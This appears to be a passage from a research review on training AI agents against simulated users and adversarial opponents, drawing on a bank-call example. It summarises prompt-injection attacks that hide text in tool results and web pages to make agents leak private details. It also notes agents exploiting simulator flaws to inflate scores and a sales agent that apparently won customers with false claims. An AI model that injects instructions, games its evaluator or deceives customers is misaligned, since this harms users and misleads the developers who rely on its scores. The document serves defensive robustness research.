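The standard errors are between 0.008 and 0.018, so both differences are probably real. The clearest exception was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the latest-only version scored 0.899 in the tournament and the summary version scored 0.500. Shen and colleagues explain that betrayal is the best reply to either choice in that game, so a player who responds to the latest policy soon settles on betrayal, which older policies only dilute.

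A summary probably cannot represent a mixture of policies in general. Suppose half of an agent's past policies act on requests immediately and the other half hand calls over. A true mixture would keep to one of these throughout a call, but a summary might combine them into a rule to act on small requests and hand over large ones, which is a new policy with different weaknesses. Even if the summary included an instruction to choose at random, the model that plays the game rereads it before every move and might choose again each time.

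A summary can also lose rare tactics. The prompt specifies patterns that recur across the past policies, so if only one simulator in ten played an impostor, the summary might leave impostors out. A true mixture of those policies would include them in 10% of calls.

Bluffing games are a good test because a player who never varies is easy to exploit. In a small poker game, the worst result was 0.324 with the summary and 0.305 with the latest policy, which is hardly an improvement. In liar's dice, the corresponding scores were 0.578 and 0.477. None of the nine methods in the tournament used the exact mixture, which draws a past policy at random for each game, so it is unclear what the summary gains or loses compared with that mixture.

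### When a transcript no longer fits

DACE can replay its attacks exactly because each one is a single message, but a call to the bank has many turns.

Suppose a stored call begins with an impostor saying they have lost their phone and need to pay the rent tonight. The old agent asked for a date of birth, got one, and offered to move the money. The impostor thanked it and read out an account number. After more training, the agent responds to the same opening by asking for a code from the customer's email. The next stored line is a date of birth, which doesn't answer the question, and the line after it thanks the agent for an offer it never made. A live impostor would have invented an excuse for not having the code, and the agent now needs to practise against that excuse.

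Recorded sessions with coding agents suggest that this happens nearly every time. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) replayed 89 sessions with new agents. One simulator could choose when to send each of the real user's messages but could not change their content or order. In 96.1% of replays, it at some point just accepted the agent's work or told the agent to continue, mostly because none of the user's messages fitted. A simulator that worked from the user's goals and the reasons behind each request did this in 5.6% of replays. These were ordinary users, but an adversarial user's next move should depend at least as much on what the agent does.

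*PersonaForge* (2026) reports that users pointed out errors in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions. Such corrections are especially hard to replay because they make no sense if the agent hasn't made the same mistake.

Some parts of a transcript remain usable. The replays in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) keep the user's opening message and a profile of the user, and a live model writes the rest. But the opening is only a small part of a long exchange, and the median user in the harder sessions took 26 turns. A developer can also replay a call up to a chosen point and train only the agent's next reply, much as RL-ADA does with recent calls. The earlier turns then fit the conversation, but the archive doesn't show how the caller would have responded to the new reply.

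### Re-enacting a stored tactic

The bank could instead store a description of the tactic and prompt a live model to act it out. For the lost-phone call, the description would cover the impostor's opening message and aim, what the impostor knows about the customer, and how the impostor reacts to requests for proof. The model could then make up an excuse about the code.

A model that improvises may depart from the tactic. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a free-form simulator could drift from its scenario or reveal facts at the wrong time. Their simulator therefore uses a language model to interpret the agent's last message, fixed rules to choose the user's next move, and a language model again to put that move into words. Improvised users can also demand too much. In 52.2% of Kim and colleagues' replays, the goal-based simulator asked for work the real user had never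 requested.

A description of a tactic may also leave out the skill that made it work. Yu and colleagues gave an untrained attacker the full list of DACE's strategies. Against four defenders not used in DACE's training, the untrained attacker succeeded an average of 34.0% of the time with the list and 33.5% without it. DACE's trained attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time without the list, so its advantage evidently came from training. But the list defines each kind of harm and each style in only one line, and a model that could read several successful examples might do much better.

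Before the bank deletes an old simulator, it can check whether a description of the simulator's tactic is good enough to replace it. The bank would need to keep the agent that the simulator once beat and have a live model re-enact the tactic against that agent. If the old simulator beat the agent in 70% of calls and the re-enactment does so in 65%, the description is probably good enough. If the re-enactment succeeds in only 30%, the bank should keep the simulator.

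## The case for a simulated user that does not change

A live model that acts out a stored tactic doesn't have to learn anything during training. The bank could therefore build one simulator, keep its weights fixed throughout, and train only the agent. Unlike a transcript, the simulator would still react to whatever the agent says.

### What freezing the simulator guarantees

Cycling requires an opponent that changes. Against a frozen simulator, each agent policy has one expected score, so a policy that was worse than another earlier in training is still worse later. The agent gains nothing by returning to it, and training becomes an ordinary search for the highest score.

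Suppose the frozen simulator in the banking example plays hurried customers in 50% of calls, callers with alarming stories in 30% and impostors in 20%, and the agent can't tell them apart. Acting at once succeeds in 69% of calls, handing over in 57% and asking questions in 54%, so the agent learns to act at once and keeps doing so. If the compromise habit that scores 0.8 against every tactic is available, the agent adopts that instead. It never did so when it trained against only the latest simulator.

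Without the compromise habit, though, the agent still handles only 30% of impostors, so it is as exploitable as before. If real callers come in the same proportions, acting at once is the right choice, because the equal mixture of habits would succeed in only 60% of calls. But fraudsters who notice the weakness will call more often, and the equal mixture does better once impostors make up more than about 38% of calls (with the other two kinds in the same ratio as before). A frozen simulator is therefore suitable for the great majority of customers, who don't adapt to the agent, but not for the few who do.

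Freezing the simulator also makes scores easier to compare. RL-ADA's win rates went up and down partly because the simulator kept changing. If the win rate rises against a frozen simulator, the agent has become better at handling that simulator. Developers can also work on making the simulator behave like real people without worrying that adversarial training will undo their work.

### Frozen simulators that learned from people

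The simulator in *MIMESIS*, built mainly at Meta, has 9 billion parameters. It first learned to predict a person's next message, using 21.2 million examples from conversations between people and AI assistants. It then learned to write a private thought before each message, using 2,155 conversations in which people had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of each reply.

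Reinforcement learning then taught it 13 difficult behaviours that the researchers had found in the same conversations. For example, it may judge an answer by a standard it never mentioned, add requirements after the agent has made progress, or decline to answer a clarifying question. It practised these in customer-support calls with a frozen support agent. A judge scored each call on whether the behaviour occurred (e), whether it came at a suitable moment (p), whether it seemed natural (n), and whether it fitted the facts of the case (c):

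reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c)/5

The reward was halved if the simulator described the behaviour instead of acting it out. It did not depend on whether the agent failed, so this simulator is difficult but not adversarial, and it never searches for a particular agent's weaknesses.

The researchers froze the simulator, MIMESIS, and trained one agent with it and another with GPT-5.5 playing the user. They then tested both agents with nine user models that neither had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS had a higher average score across eight kinds of task with all nine user models, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Its overall mean was 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other agent.

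The researchers then raised the mean to 31.1 without changing the simulator. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts and reactions and wrote notes on how the agent could have replied better. Training gave more weight to the words the agent would have been more likely to choose if it had seen the notes. Because the simulator stayed the same, the researchers could directly compare the training curves with and without coaching.

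The nine comparisons all test the same trained agents, so one lucky training run could have raised every score. None of the nine user models had learned to exploit the agent. Both training simulators were frozen, so the experiment shows that the choice of frozen simulator matters, but it doesn't test whether an adapting simulator would have been better.

One likely reason for GPT-5.5's poor showing is that it is too easy to please. In customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, a fixed agent succeeded with 63.6% of real users but with 82% to 84% of the users played by GPT-5.5 and two other leading models. Freezing a simulator that is too easy keeps it that way, while training it adversarially would at least make it harder.

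Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested with real people how the choice of simulator affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. Three of their simulators were versions of a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. The fourth was the same model after fine-tuning on messages that people had written to chatbots.

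In the user study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. Each participant saw replies from two assistants side by side for at least five turns, and the conversation continued from the reply they preferred. The researchers also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. The last column below gives scores out of 100 with a simulator that none of the assistants had trained with.

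| Simulator used in training | Wins over untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins over untrained assistant with people | Score with unfamiliar simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 61.1 |
| Prompted model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 73.0 |
| Prompted model with real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested | 74.7 |
| The same with varied personas | 61.3% | not tested | 76.8 |
| Model fine-tuned on human messages | 68.4% | 58.1% | 82.8 |

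People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%). They preferred it to the assistant trained with the simplest prompted model 57.3% of the time, and they couldn't distinguish that assistant from the untrained one. The last column somewhat favours the fine-tuned simulator, because the unfamiliar simulator was also fine-tuned on human messages, though later ones written to different chatbots. The study with people doesn't have this problem.

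A larger simulator helped only if it was fine-tuned on human data. Training with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator raised the assistant's win rate against its untrained version on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. Newer and larger prompted simulators brought no significant gain.

Training scores can be misleading even when the simulated user does not change. When assistants trained with the simplest prompted model, their scores with that simulator rose from 68.5 to 88.5, yet people saw no improvement. The assistants had overfitted to their only training partner, and there was no cycle because that partner stayed the same.

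### When the simulator nearly always gives the same reply

In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of failure is systematic. Language models tend towards mode collapse, meaning they keep giving their most typical response where real people would give many different ones. An agent trained against such a model learns a narrow strategy that exploits the typical response but fails with other simulators and with people. The paper calls this simulator collapse and gives a formal theory of it.

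An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose the bank's agent has to tell customers that a refund will take a week. The simulator politely accepts this 95% of the time, while half of real customers object. A stock apology satisfies 95% of the customers who accept and 20% of those who object. Explaining the delay and offering alternatives satisfies 80% of each group.

In training, the apology succeeds 91% of the time and the explanation 80%, so the agent learns to apologise. With real customers, the apology succeeds only 58% of the time. More training with the same simulator doesn't help, because the apology is the best response to that simulator. The agent also gets little practice with objections, because in a group of eight calls there is a 66% chance that all eight simulated customers accept.

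The first remedy that Yu, Tomlin and colleagues propose is Verbalized Sampling, in which the simulator lists a range of possible replies with their probabilities and the system draws one of them. This brings out responses that the model can give but rarely does. In this example, apologizing works better than explaining only if more than 80% of the simulated customers accept the delay. If Verbalized Sampling lowered that share from 95% to 60%, the apology would succeed only 65% of the time in training, and the agent would learn to explain instead.

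Their other remedy is Co-Training, in which the agent trains against a population of simulators that are also learning. A strategy that exploits one simulator's habits is then less likely to work on the rest. The variety comes from simulators learning at the same time rather than from old checkpoints, so Co-Training is a version of the managed population and provides only indirect evidence about pools of past opponents.

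The researchers tested both remedies on three benchmarks, including customer service with tools and persuading people to donate to charity. Compared with training against a single simulator, Verbalized Sampling raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9%, and Co-Training by up to 14%. A study with people found a similar gain. Typical gains are probably smaller than these maximums. The results still suggest that much of the benefit comes from variety alone, since Verbalized Sampling leaves the simulator's weights frozen.

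This objection is strong against freezing an ordinary assistant model and asking it to play the customer, but weaker against a simulator that has learned from many different people. Suh and colleagues froze a single such simulator, and the assistant they trained with it did better with real users. Yet using more than one simulator doesn't guarantee enough variety. In the IB-RL experiments, a baseline trained with three simulators still performed worse when its counterpart changed.

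### Frozen weights don't mean fixed behaviour

A simulator's next message depends on the conversation so far, and the agent writes half of that conversation. As the agent changes, it can lead a frozen simulator into conversations unlike any in the simulator's training data. Suh and colleagues warn that the simulator may then behave unrealistically and that the agent may learn to exploit this. In *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, Lin and Tomlin (2025) give the example of an adversarial prompt that makes the simulated user cooperate. They argue that, with enough training, the agent will find such a prompt if the prompt earns a high reward, even though it wouldn't work on a person.

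This weakens the claim that scores against a frozen simulator are comparable. A rise from 70% to 80% could mean that the agent serves customers better, or that it has found a phrase that makes the simulator agree to anything. Adversarial training would push the simulator to stop responding to the phrase this way, but freezing it leaves the flaw in place.

Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice conversation from a real one and having the simulator write only the next few turns, so that its errors have less time to build up. The drawback is that the agent may not learn to ask questions that help only much later in a call. They also suggest collecting new conversations between people and the improved agent and retraining the simulator on them. The simulator would then change during training, but to match real users rather than to find the agent's weaknesses.

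An agent's advantage with its own simulator can also appear or disappear during training. In an exploratory experiment in *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), one agent trained with a 20-billion-parameter simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter simulator. After four passes through the training tasks, the agents had advantages of 3.9 and 8.8 points with their own simulators. After eight passes, the ordering had reversed. A developer who tested for overfitting only once could have reached either conclusion, depending on when they tested.

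### Changing the callers but not the model that plays them

*SEAD* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps part of the simulated user fixed and lets the rest adapt. Its agent, developed at the delivery company Meituan, phones restaurant owners and tries to persuade them to join a promotion. The adaptive part, called the profile controller, chooses what kind of owner the agent will call, and a frozen 14-billion-parameter model plays that owner.

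A profile sets the owner's initial cooperativeness (five levels), emotional state (four levels) and trust in the agent (six levels), which makes 120 combinations. It also includes habits taken from real calls, such as asking whether the caller is an AI or worrying about the cost. During the call, the frozen model raises or lowers the owner's cooperation, mood and trust according to how well the agent does.

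After each batch of calls, the controller updates the agent's success rate c for each combination. It then samples combinations in proportion to

1 − |c − 0.5|

so the agent most often meets owners whom it persuades about half the time. The controller adapts to the agent, but it can't decide the outcome of a call once the call has begun.

Dai and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call an unfair game. An owner can refuse any offer, however good, so a model rewarded for controlling the outcome doesn't need to find a real weakness. They tested this by also training the model that plays the owner.

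| How the user side works | Calls in which the owner agrees | How human the owner seems (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Model that plays the owner also trains | 35.2% | 3.3 |
| Model stays fixed, no profile sampling | 47.7% | not listed |
| Fixed model, profiles sampled without regard to results | 50.2% | 4.7 |
| Full SEAD | 52.0% | 4.7 |

The agent succeeded in 38.7% of calls before any training, so training against the adversarial owner made it slightly worse. The researchers explain that this owner learned to accept or hang up regardless of what the agent said. This is good evidence against rewarding a simulator for the outcome alone, but weaker evidence about systems such as RL-ADA, which also reward the simulator for sounding like a real customer.

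Most of the improvement came from keeping the model fixed. Adapting the choice of profiles to the agent's results added only 1.8 points, and that gain may be noise. Its standard error is about 2.2 points if each figure comes from about 1,000 calls, the number Dai and colleagues use to compare costs. All these results depend on simulated owners, and a real one might be harder to persuade.

### Whether a moving choice among fixed users can cause forgetting

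Even if each user stays the same, the agent's training changes when the mix of users changes. In the banking example, a changing mix is enough to restart the cycle if three frozen simulators each play one tactic, SEAD's rule sets how often each one calls, and the agent can't tell them apart.

| Agent's current habit | Hurried customers | Alarming stories | Impostors | Best response to this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
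| Acts at once | 26% | 39% | 35% | Ask questions |
| Asks questions | 35% | 26% | 39% | Hand over |
| Hands over | 39% | 35% | 26% | Act at once |

If the agent trains to a best response before the rule updates the mix, it goes through all three habits and returns to the first. Its success with hurried customers falls from 0.9 to 0.3, then rises to 0.6 and back to 0.9. So changing the mix of users can cause both forgetting and cycling, even when each user is fixed.

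But the pressure to switch is much weaker than with an adversarial simulator. Each switch raises the agent's success rate from 57% to 64%, rather than from 30% to 90% as in the original cycle. As with prioritized sampling from an opponent pool, small steps with frequent updates bring the agent to the equal mixture of habits and keep it there. Near that mixture, the agent succeeds with every kind of caller more than half the time, so if it starts to neglect one kind, that kind of caller appears more often.

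SEAD's rule also limits the forgetting that comes from lack of practice. A profile's weight is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and never falls below 0.5, even if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With 120 combinations, each one gets at least one call in 239 on average, or about one every four batches of 60. By comparison, the (1 − x)² weighting used in some opponent pools never selects an opponent that the agent always beats.

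The rule is less helpful once the agent has lost a skill. If the agent's success with distrustful owners falls from 50% to zero, those owners get half as much weight as before, even though the agent now needs more practice with them. The rule uses only the current success rate, which doesn't distinguish a forgotten skill from an impossible caller. A developer could distinguish them by saving the agent's best past success rate for each profile, then give extra calls to any profile where the current rate has fallen well below it.

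## Whether opponent pools stabilize training

Three research teams have trained agents both with and without past opponents. These comparisons test the benefit of a pool more directly than the theory of fictitious play can. One team trained a salesperson agent and a customer agent together, and the other two trained agents against attackers that insert text into tool outputs.

Training against past opponents might prevent a run from collapsing, or it might only make the final agent somewhat better. The only collapse occurred in the sales experiment, where the researchers removed both the pool and another safeguard at the same time.

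### A salesperson and a customer who learn together

Wang and colleagues built IB-RL for phone calls in which a salesperson asks a potential car buyer to accept a follow-up on the messaging app WeChat. The buyer's budget and worries are private. Both models in the main experiment have 9 billion parameters. They start by imitating about 50,000 real calls and then practise with 3,000 simulated customer profiles.

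The salesperson and customer models learn separately from the same conversations. A judge model bases 80% of the salesperson's reward on the outcome of the call and 20% on individual turns, and it rewards the customer for realism and rational decisions. GRPO compares the salesperson's rewards only with each other and updates the salesperson's weights using only the words the salesperson produced. It does the same for the customer.

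When the researchers removed this separation and gave both models one shared reward, the salesperson's score on the main test fell from 89.6% to 38.0%, well below the 62.8% it scored before any reinforcement learning. The two models had learned habits that raised their shared reward without making the salesperson more persuasive. A version that kept separate rewards but compared them against a common average scored 78.8%. Both versions presumably kept the opponent pool, so a pool evidently can't make up for a badly designed reward.

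Each side has a pool of its own past checkpoints. In 70% of training iterations, the current salesperson faces the current customer. In 20%, the current salesperson faces a past customer checkpoint, and in 10%, the current customer faces a past salesperson checkpoint.

The customer also gets half as many updates as the salesperson, at a tenth of the learning rate, so it should change roughly a twentieth as fast. This could stabilize training even without a pool, because the salesperson practises against a nearly frozen simulator.

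Wang and colleagues then removed both the pool and the slower customer updates. The salesperson's reward held up for about 25 iterations, then fell as its replies turned into repetitive templates. The researchers stopped the run at iteration 39 of a planned 90. The full system's reward also dipped but later recovered. The stopped run probably wouldn't have, because GRPO learns from differences between replies, and a model that repeats itself produces few.

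The researchers didn't test the pool and the slower updates separately because of the cost, and they say the result supports only the combination. The slower updates are at least as plausible a cause as the pool. They slow the customer about twentyfold, while the pool replaces the salesperson's opponent only a fifth of the time. Two more runs, one with each change alone, would help separate the explanations.

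### How IB-RL compares with training against frozen customers

In the main test, GPT-5.5 played customers with 500 new profiles and took three calls for each. The headline score is the share of profiles for which at least one of the three calls succeeded. Wang and colleagues also report the share with at least two successes and the share with three. The average of these three shares is the success rate per call.

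| Customer used in training | At least one success in three calls | Success per call |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 62.8% | 29.9% |
| Frozen 9-billion-parameter customer | 78.8% | 42.9% |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.6% | 52.9% |
| Three frozen models, one chosen at random each time | 64.2% | 31.5% |
| IB-RL's learning customer | 89.6% | 58.9% |

IB-RL beats the best frozen customer by 5 points on the headline score and 6 points per call. The difference is statistically significant, but the test accounts only for variation between profiles and calls, and the reported results come from one training run of each version. The comparison is also between a frozen customer and the whole IB-RL system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of past checkpoints.

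Training against three frozen models worked much worse than training against DeepSeek V4 Pro alone, which is surprising because DeepSeek was one of the three. Wang and colleagues suggest that what the salesperson learned from the other two models interfered with what it learned from DeepSeek. Opponent pools usually contain earlier versions of one learning customer, but these were different models, so the result is only weak evidence about the usual kind of pool. Unless this was an unlucky run, it does show that adding opponents can make an agent worse.

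A smaller, 4-billion-parameter IB-RL salesperson also beat its best rival trained against a frozen customer, by 53.4% to 37.2%. But its hallucination rate was 28.6%, compared with 9.7% for the rival, so it may have won some customers with false claims. The larger model didn't have this problem.

The researchers also trained two negotiators together in the bargaining game over books, hats and balls. The table shows how often each agent reached a deal.

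| Agent | With its training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with frozen Qwen model | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| IB-RL, negotiator A | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |
| IB-RL, negotiator B | 97.4% | 92.9% | 92.7% | 70.6% |

An agent could reach more deals by giving everything away, so the points each agent kept also matter. With failed negotiations counted as zero, IB-RL's negotiators earned 56% and 63% of their maximum possible points against GLM-5.2, while the DeepSeek-trained agent earned 52%. Both IB-RL negotiators therefore did better in this test, but negotiator A's improvement was smaller than the agreement rates suggest. IB-RL's agents also adapted to each other, since they reached a deal far more often as a pair than either did with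 a copy of itself.

### The loss from a change of customer

Wang and colleagues define the loss from a change of counterpart as the agent's average reward with its training partner minus its average reward with new partners. They prove that

loss = Cov(R, 1 − w)

where Cov is the covariance over training conversations and R is the reward for a conversation. The weight w compares how likely the customer's side of that conversation is with new customers and with the training customer. It is above 1 for conversations that will become more common and below 1 for those that will become rarer. The loss is positive when the agent does best in the conversations that will become rarer.

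The bank's refund example shows how this works. The frozen simulator accepts a week's delay 95% of the time, and real customers accept it 50% of the time. So w is 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 for a customer who accepts and 0.50/0.05 = 10 for one who objects. A stock apology satisfies 95% of the customers who accept and 20% of those who object. Because w averages 1 over the training conversations, the covariance is just the average of R × (1 − w):

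0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.526) + 0.05 × 0.20 × (1 − 10) ≈ 0.34

The agent's success therefore falls from 91.25% to 57.5%, a loss of about 34 percentage points. If it instead explains the delay and offers alternatives, it satisfies 80% of both groups, so its reward does not depend on w and its success does not fall.

The formula works only if the training customer has some chance of saying anything a new customer might say. Otherwise, the training conversations omit some that matter. The paper reverses this condition, requiring new customers to be able to say whatever the training customer says. Both conditions hold in principle, because ordinary sampling from a language model gives every message at least a tiny probability. But if the simulator almost never objects, a developer would need a huge number of transcripts to estimate the loss.

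By this formula, past customers reduce the loss if they make the training conversations more like those with new customers. A pool of old simulators that all accept the delay would not help. A pool is also not always necessary. In bargaining, the agreement rate of the agent trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro rose 2.0 points when the agent switched to GLM-5.2. The Qwen-trained agent's rate fell 10.3 points, and the rates of IB-RL's negotiators fell 2.6 and 4.5 points.

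### Past opponents for one side or both

CoER gives a better test of training against past opponents because Zhang and colleagues changed how they used history and kept most other things the same. Their agent does tasks in seven settings, including banking, travel and shopping, while the attacker hides instructions in tool results. Both start from the same 9-billion-parameter model, but the attacker is first trained to imitate 3,995 successful attack conversations generated with stronger models.

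Each side has four slots for old checkpoints. A new checkpoint is on probation in one slot until it has at least 32 results in each setting, and checkpoints with higher average rewards are more likely to get the other slots. An attacker that the agent has learned to resist may therefore be dropped from the pool, as in a managed population.

In 40% of attacked practice runs, the current agent faces the current attacker. The current agent faces an old attacker in 25%, and the current attacker faces an old agent in another 25%. The remaining 10% use fixed attack templates. For the ablation (an experiment that removes part of a system to see what it contributes), the researchers also trained versions in which only one side or neither side met old opponents. When only one side did, it met them in 50% of runs.

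The versions differ in how much training each side gets, because a run between two current models trains both, while a run with a frozen opponent or template trains only the side that is still learning. The last two columns show the agents' results on 1,187 test cases with an adaptive attacker, measured before CoER's final training stage.

| Who met past opponents | Practice runs that trained the agent | Practice runs that trained the attacker | Tasks completed safely | Attacks that succeeded |
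|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 100% | 90% | 51.73% (614) | 28.48% |
| Agent only | 100% | 40% | 52.15% (619) | 27.97% |
| Attacker only | 50% | 90% | 52.65% (625) | 27.55% |
| Both sides | 75% | 65% | 54.09% (642) | 26.37% |

Training the agent against old attackers, the direct remedy for forgetting, added only five safe completions by itself. Training the attacker against old agents added 11, and doing both added 28. These differences are small. If results for different versions were independent, the gap between any two would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller because all the versions faced the same cases.

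The version without history didn't collapse either, so past opponents weren't necessary to keep this kind of training going. The researchers tested it after 550 updates, compared with 430 for the version with history on both sides.

History had a clearer effect on the attacker. In cases where an attack reached the untrained agent, the attacker succeeded 57.40% of the time when neither side had trained against old opponents, 58.20% when only the agent had, 63.10% when only the attacker had, and 65.65% when both had. Old agents defend themselves in different ways, which may give the attacker more to learn from. A bank might likewise find that training against old opponents improves its simulator more than its agent.

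The test favours the version with history on both sides, because the attacker used to test every agent came from that version's own training run. Its agent had already practised against that attacker or similar ones, while the other agents had not. On fixed attack templates, the agent without history did slightly better, completing 70.63% of tasks safely compared with 70.04%, but this difference is well within the noise.

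### Why three evaluation seeds are not three training runs

Zhang and colleagues also tested their main checkpoints with three evaluation seeds, which are numbers that determine a program's random choices, including the words the models generate during the test. The agent without history completed 52.93% of tasks safely, with a standard deviation of 1.05 points, and the agent with history on both sides completed 54.84%, with a standard deviation of 0.80. The second checkpoint is therefore fairly likely to be better than the first against this attacker.

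The result is weaker evidence that past opponents caused the difference. Training also involves random choices, so the same method would produce a somewhat different agent each time it was run. Testing one agent three times shows how consistent that agent is, but not whether the training method works. Zhang and colleagues state that their standard deviations measure only variation in evaluation.

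If scores from repeated training runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, two runs of the same method would differ about half the time by at least 1.9 points, the gap that CoER's history appears to produce. The actual standard deviation could be smaller or larger, and measuring it would require repeated training runs.

### What the supervised stage added

The final stage of CoER had a much larger effect. Two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carried out training tasks while saved attackers tried to mislead them. The researchers kept only safe, successful examples and trained the agent to imitate 5,760 of them. Safe completion rose from 54.84% to 76.24%, and successful attacks fell from 25.78% to 0.22%.

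History added 1.9 points to the share of tasks completed safely, compared with 21.4 points from the examples from stronger models. The original model completed 39.60% of tasks safely, and reinforcement learning against fixed templates raised this to 46.70%. Training with a learning attacker but no history reached 52.93%.

The saved attackers also contributed to this last step by supplying the attacks that the stronger models had to resist. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of these attackers by comparing examples collected under them with the same number collected under fixed templates.

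| Agent before imitation | Examples with fixed attacks | Examples with saved attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.97% | 66.98% |
| Trained with history on both sides | 65.04% | 75.40% |

Using saved attackers instead of fixed templates added 8 points for the original model and more than 10 for the co-trained one. Saved attackers seem to be far more useful for collecting good examples than as opponents in reinforcement learning. But the newest attacker alone might have worked just as well, since the comparison was with fixed templates, and each version was trained only once. The idea is still promising for a bank, which could have experienced staff or a stronger model handle calls from its old simulators, then train the agent on the successful calls.

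### Training a web agent against every earlier attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ARLAS, which relies much more heavily on history. Its agent carries out tasks on simulated web pages and has access to invented private details, such as a password. At every step, the attacker adds text to the page to trick the agent into entering some of those details.

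If the agent leaks anything, the attacker gets 1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes the task safely, the rewards are reversed. Both get −1 if the agent fails the task without leaking anything, so the game isn't strictly zero-sum, although the paper calls it that. Before reinforcement learning, both sides imitate successful examples from larger models.

The agent then trains against attackers drawn uniformly from all checkpoints so far. By the 15th and last iteration, the newest attacker appears in only about 7% of the agent's practice. The attacker always faces the newest agent, so that it looks for current weaknesses. The researchers chose this design to keep the agent from forgetting how to resist one kind of attack while learning to resist another.

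They also trained a version in which the newest agent always faced the newest attacker, then tested the final agents from both versions against attackers from several sources. The table shows how often a 12-billion-parameter agent leaked private details.

| Attacker in the test | Agent trained with only the newest attacker | Agent trained with all past attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 3% |
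| From SPAG, another training method | 6% | 6% |
| From the run with only the newest attacker | 10% | 6% |
| From the run with all past attackers | 41% | 34% |
| Average | 15% | 12% |

The average falls by 3 points, and both agents completed 48% of their tasks on average. Most of the improvement comes from the last attacker in the table, which the agent trained with past attackers had already met in its own run. The agent with history on both sides had the same advantage in CoER. But the agent trained with past attackers also did better against the other run's final attacker, so familiarity can't explain the whole gap.

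The two runs' attackers differ much more than their agents. Against the original, untrained agent, the attacker from the run with past attackers succeeded 55% of the time, compared with only 11% for the attacker from the other run. Both attackers had trained only against the newest agent. Meeting old attackers may have made the agent a better training partner, which produced a stronger attacker, or the other run's attacker may have failed to learn much for unrelated reasons. Either way, the agent that met past attackers also trained against far stronger attacks, so the ablation doesn't isolate the benefit of remembering old attacks.

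AgentDojo, a benchmark with tasks and attacks that neither agent had trained on, gives a fairer comparison. Attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time against the original model, 6.6% against the agent trained with only the newest attacker, and 5.4% against the agent trained with all the attackers. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that a population of past attackers is critical to robustness. However, SPAG also pairs only the newest models, and its agent matched ARLAS at 5.4%. An agent can evidently reach the same result without past attackers, though this doesn't show that they are useless, because SPAG uses a different learning algorithm.

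ARLAS was less successful with a 14-billion-parameter model from another family. The final attacker made the original agent leak 12% of the time and the fully trained agent 17% of the time, so training against every past attacker didn't reliably protect this agent even against attackers from the same run. The original model rarely leaked against weak attackers, so early training had little to improve. The researchers didn't repeat the ablation with this model.

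They report averages over three random seeds but don't say whether they trained three times or tested the same checkpoints three times. If they trained three times, the small standard error of 0.1 points on AgentDojo would make the 1.2-point difference there quite convincing. If they only tested three times, the difference has the same limitation as CoER's result.

### Training that stayed stable without past opponents

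Other experiments suggest that rewards and learning algorithms can matter as much as the choice of opponent. Bullwinkel and colleagues used no opponent pool in their jailbreak training. They compared several versions of their method over 300 steps with three random seeds, and all trained stably. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this kind of training and used a different algorithm.

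Bullwinkel and colleagues did use GRPO, but with two additions that may have helped. They trained the attacker alone first, so that the defender wouldn't dominate from the start. They also put each kind of reward on a common scale before combining them, so that one wouldn't outweigh the others. Like IB-RL's separate rewards, the details of the learning signal may have prevented problems that a developer might otherwise try to fix with an opponent pool.

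A pool also helps little if its members are bad training partners. If Dai and colleagues had saved their adversarially trained restaurant owners, the agent would only have trained on more calls whose result it couldn't influence.

Two other studies varied the opponents without testing past checkpoints. In *MARSHAL* (2025), an agent trained on a small poker game against a fixed expert scored zero in several other games, while agents trained through self-play generalized better. Wallace and colleagues found that training against a single defender often narrowed their attacker to one type of strategy, while training against many different defenders made its attacks more varied.

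DACE's archive is a closer comparison, though it stores old attacks rather than old models. Removing replay from DACE had a larger effect than removing past opponents did in either injection experiment, but DACE's scores varied widely depending on which model judged the replies.

### How large the effects are and how many runs they need

An effect as small as CoER's takes many training runs to confirm. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, researchers would need about 18 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.9-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. A collapse can be confirmed with far fewer runs. If four runs without IB-RL's safeguards all collapsed and four runs with them all finished, chance alone would produce a split at least that extreme about 3% of the time.

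The last two rows show the effects of other design choices for scale.

| System | What the researchers removed | What they measured | Without it | With it | Training runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-RL | Opponent pool and slower customer updates, together | Whether training collapsed | Reward decayed from about iteration 25; run stopped at 39 of 90 | No collapse | One |
| CoER | Past opponents for both sides | Tasks completed safely, one evaluation | 51.73% | 54.09% | One |
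| CoER | Past opponents for both sides | Tasks completed safely, three evaluation seeds | 52.93% | 54.84% | One, the same as above |
| ARLAS | Past attackers | Leaks, averaged over four attackers | 15% | 12% | Unclear; three seeds of an unspecified kind |
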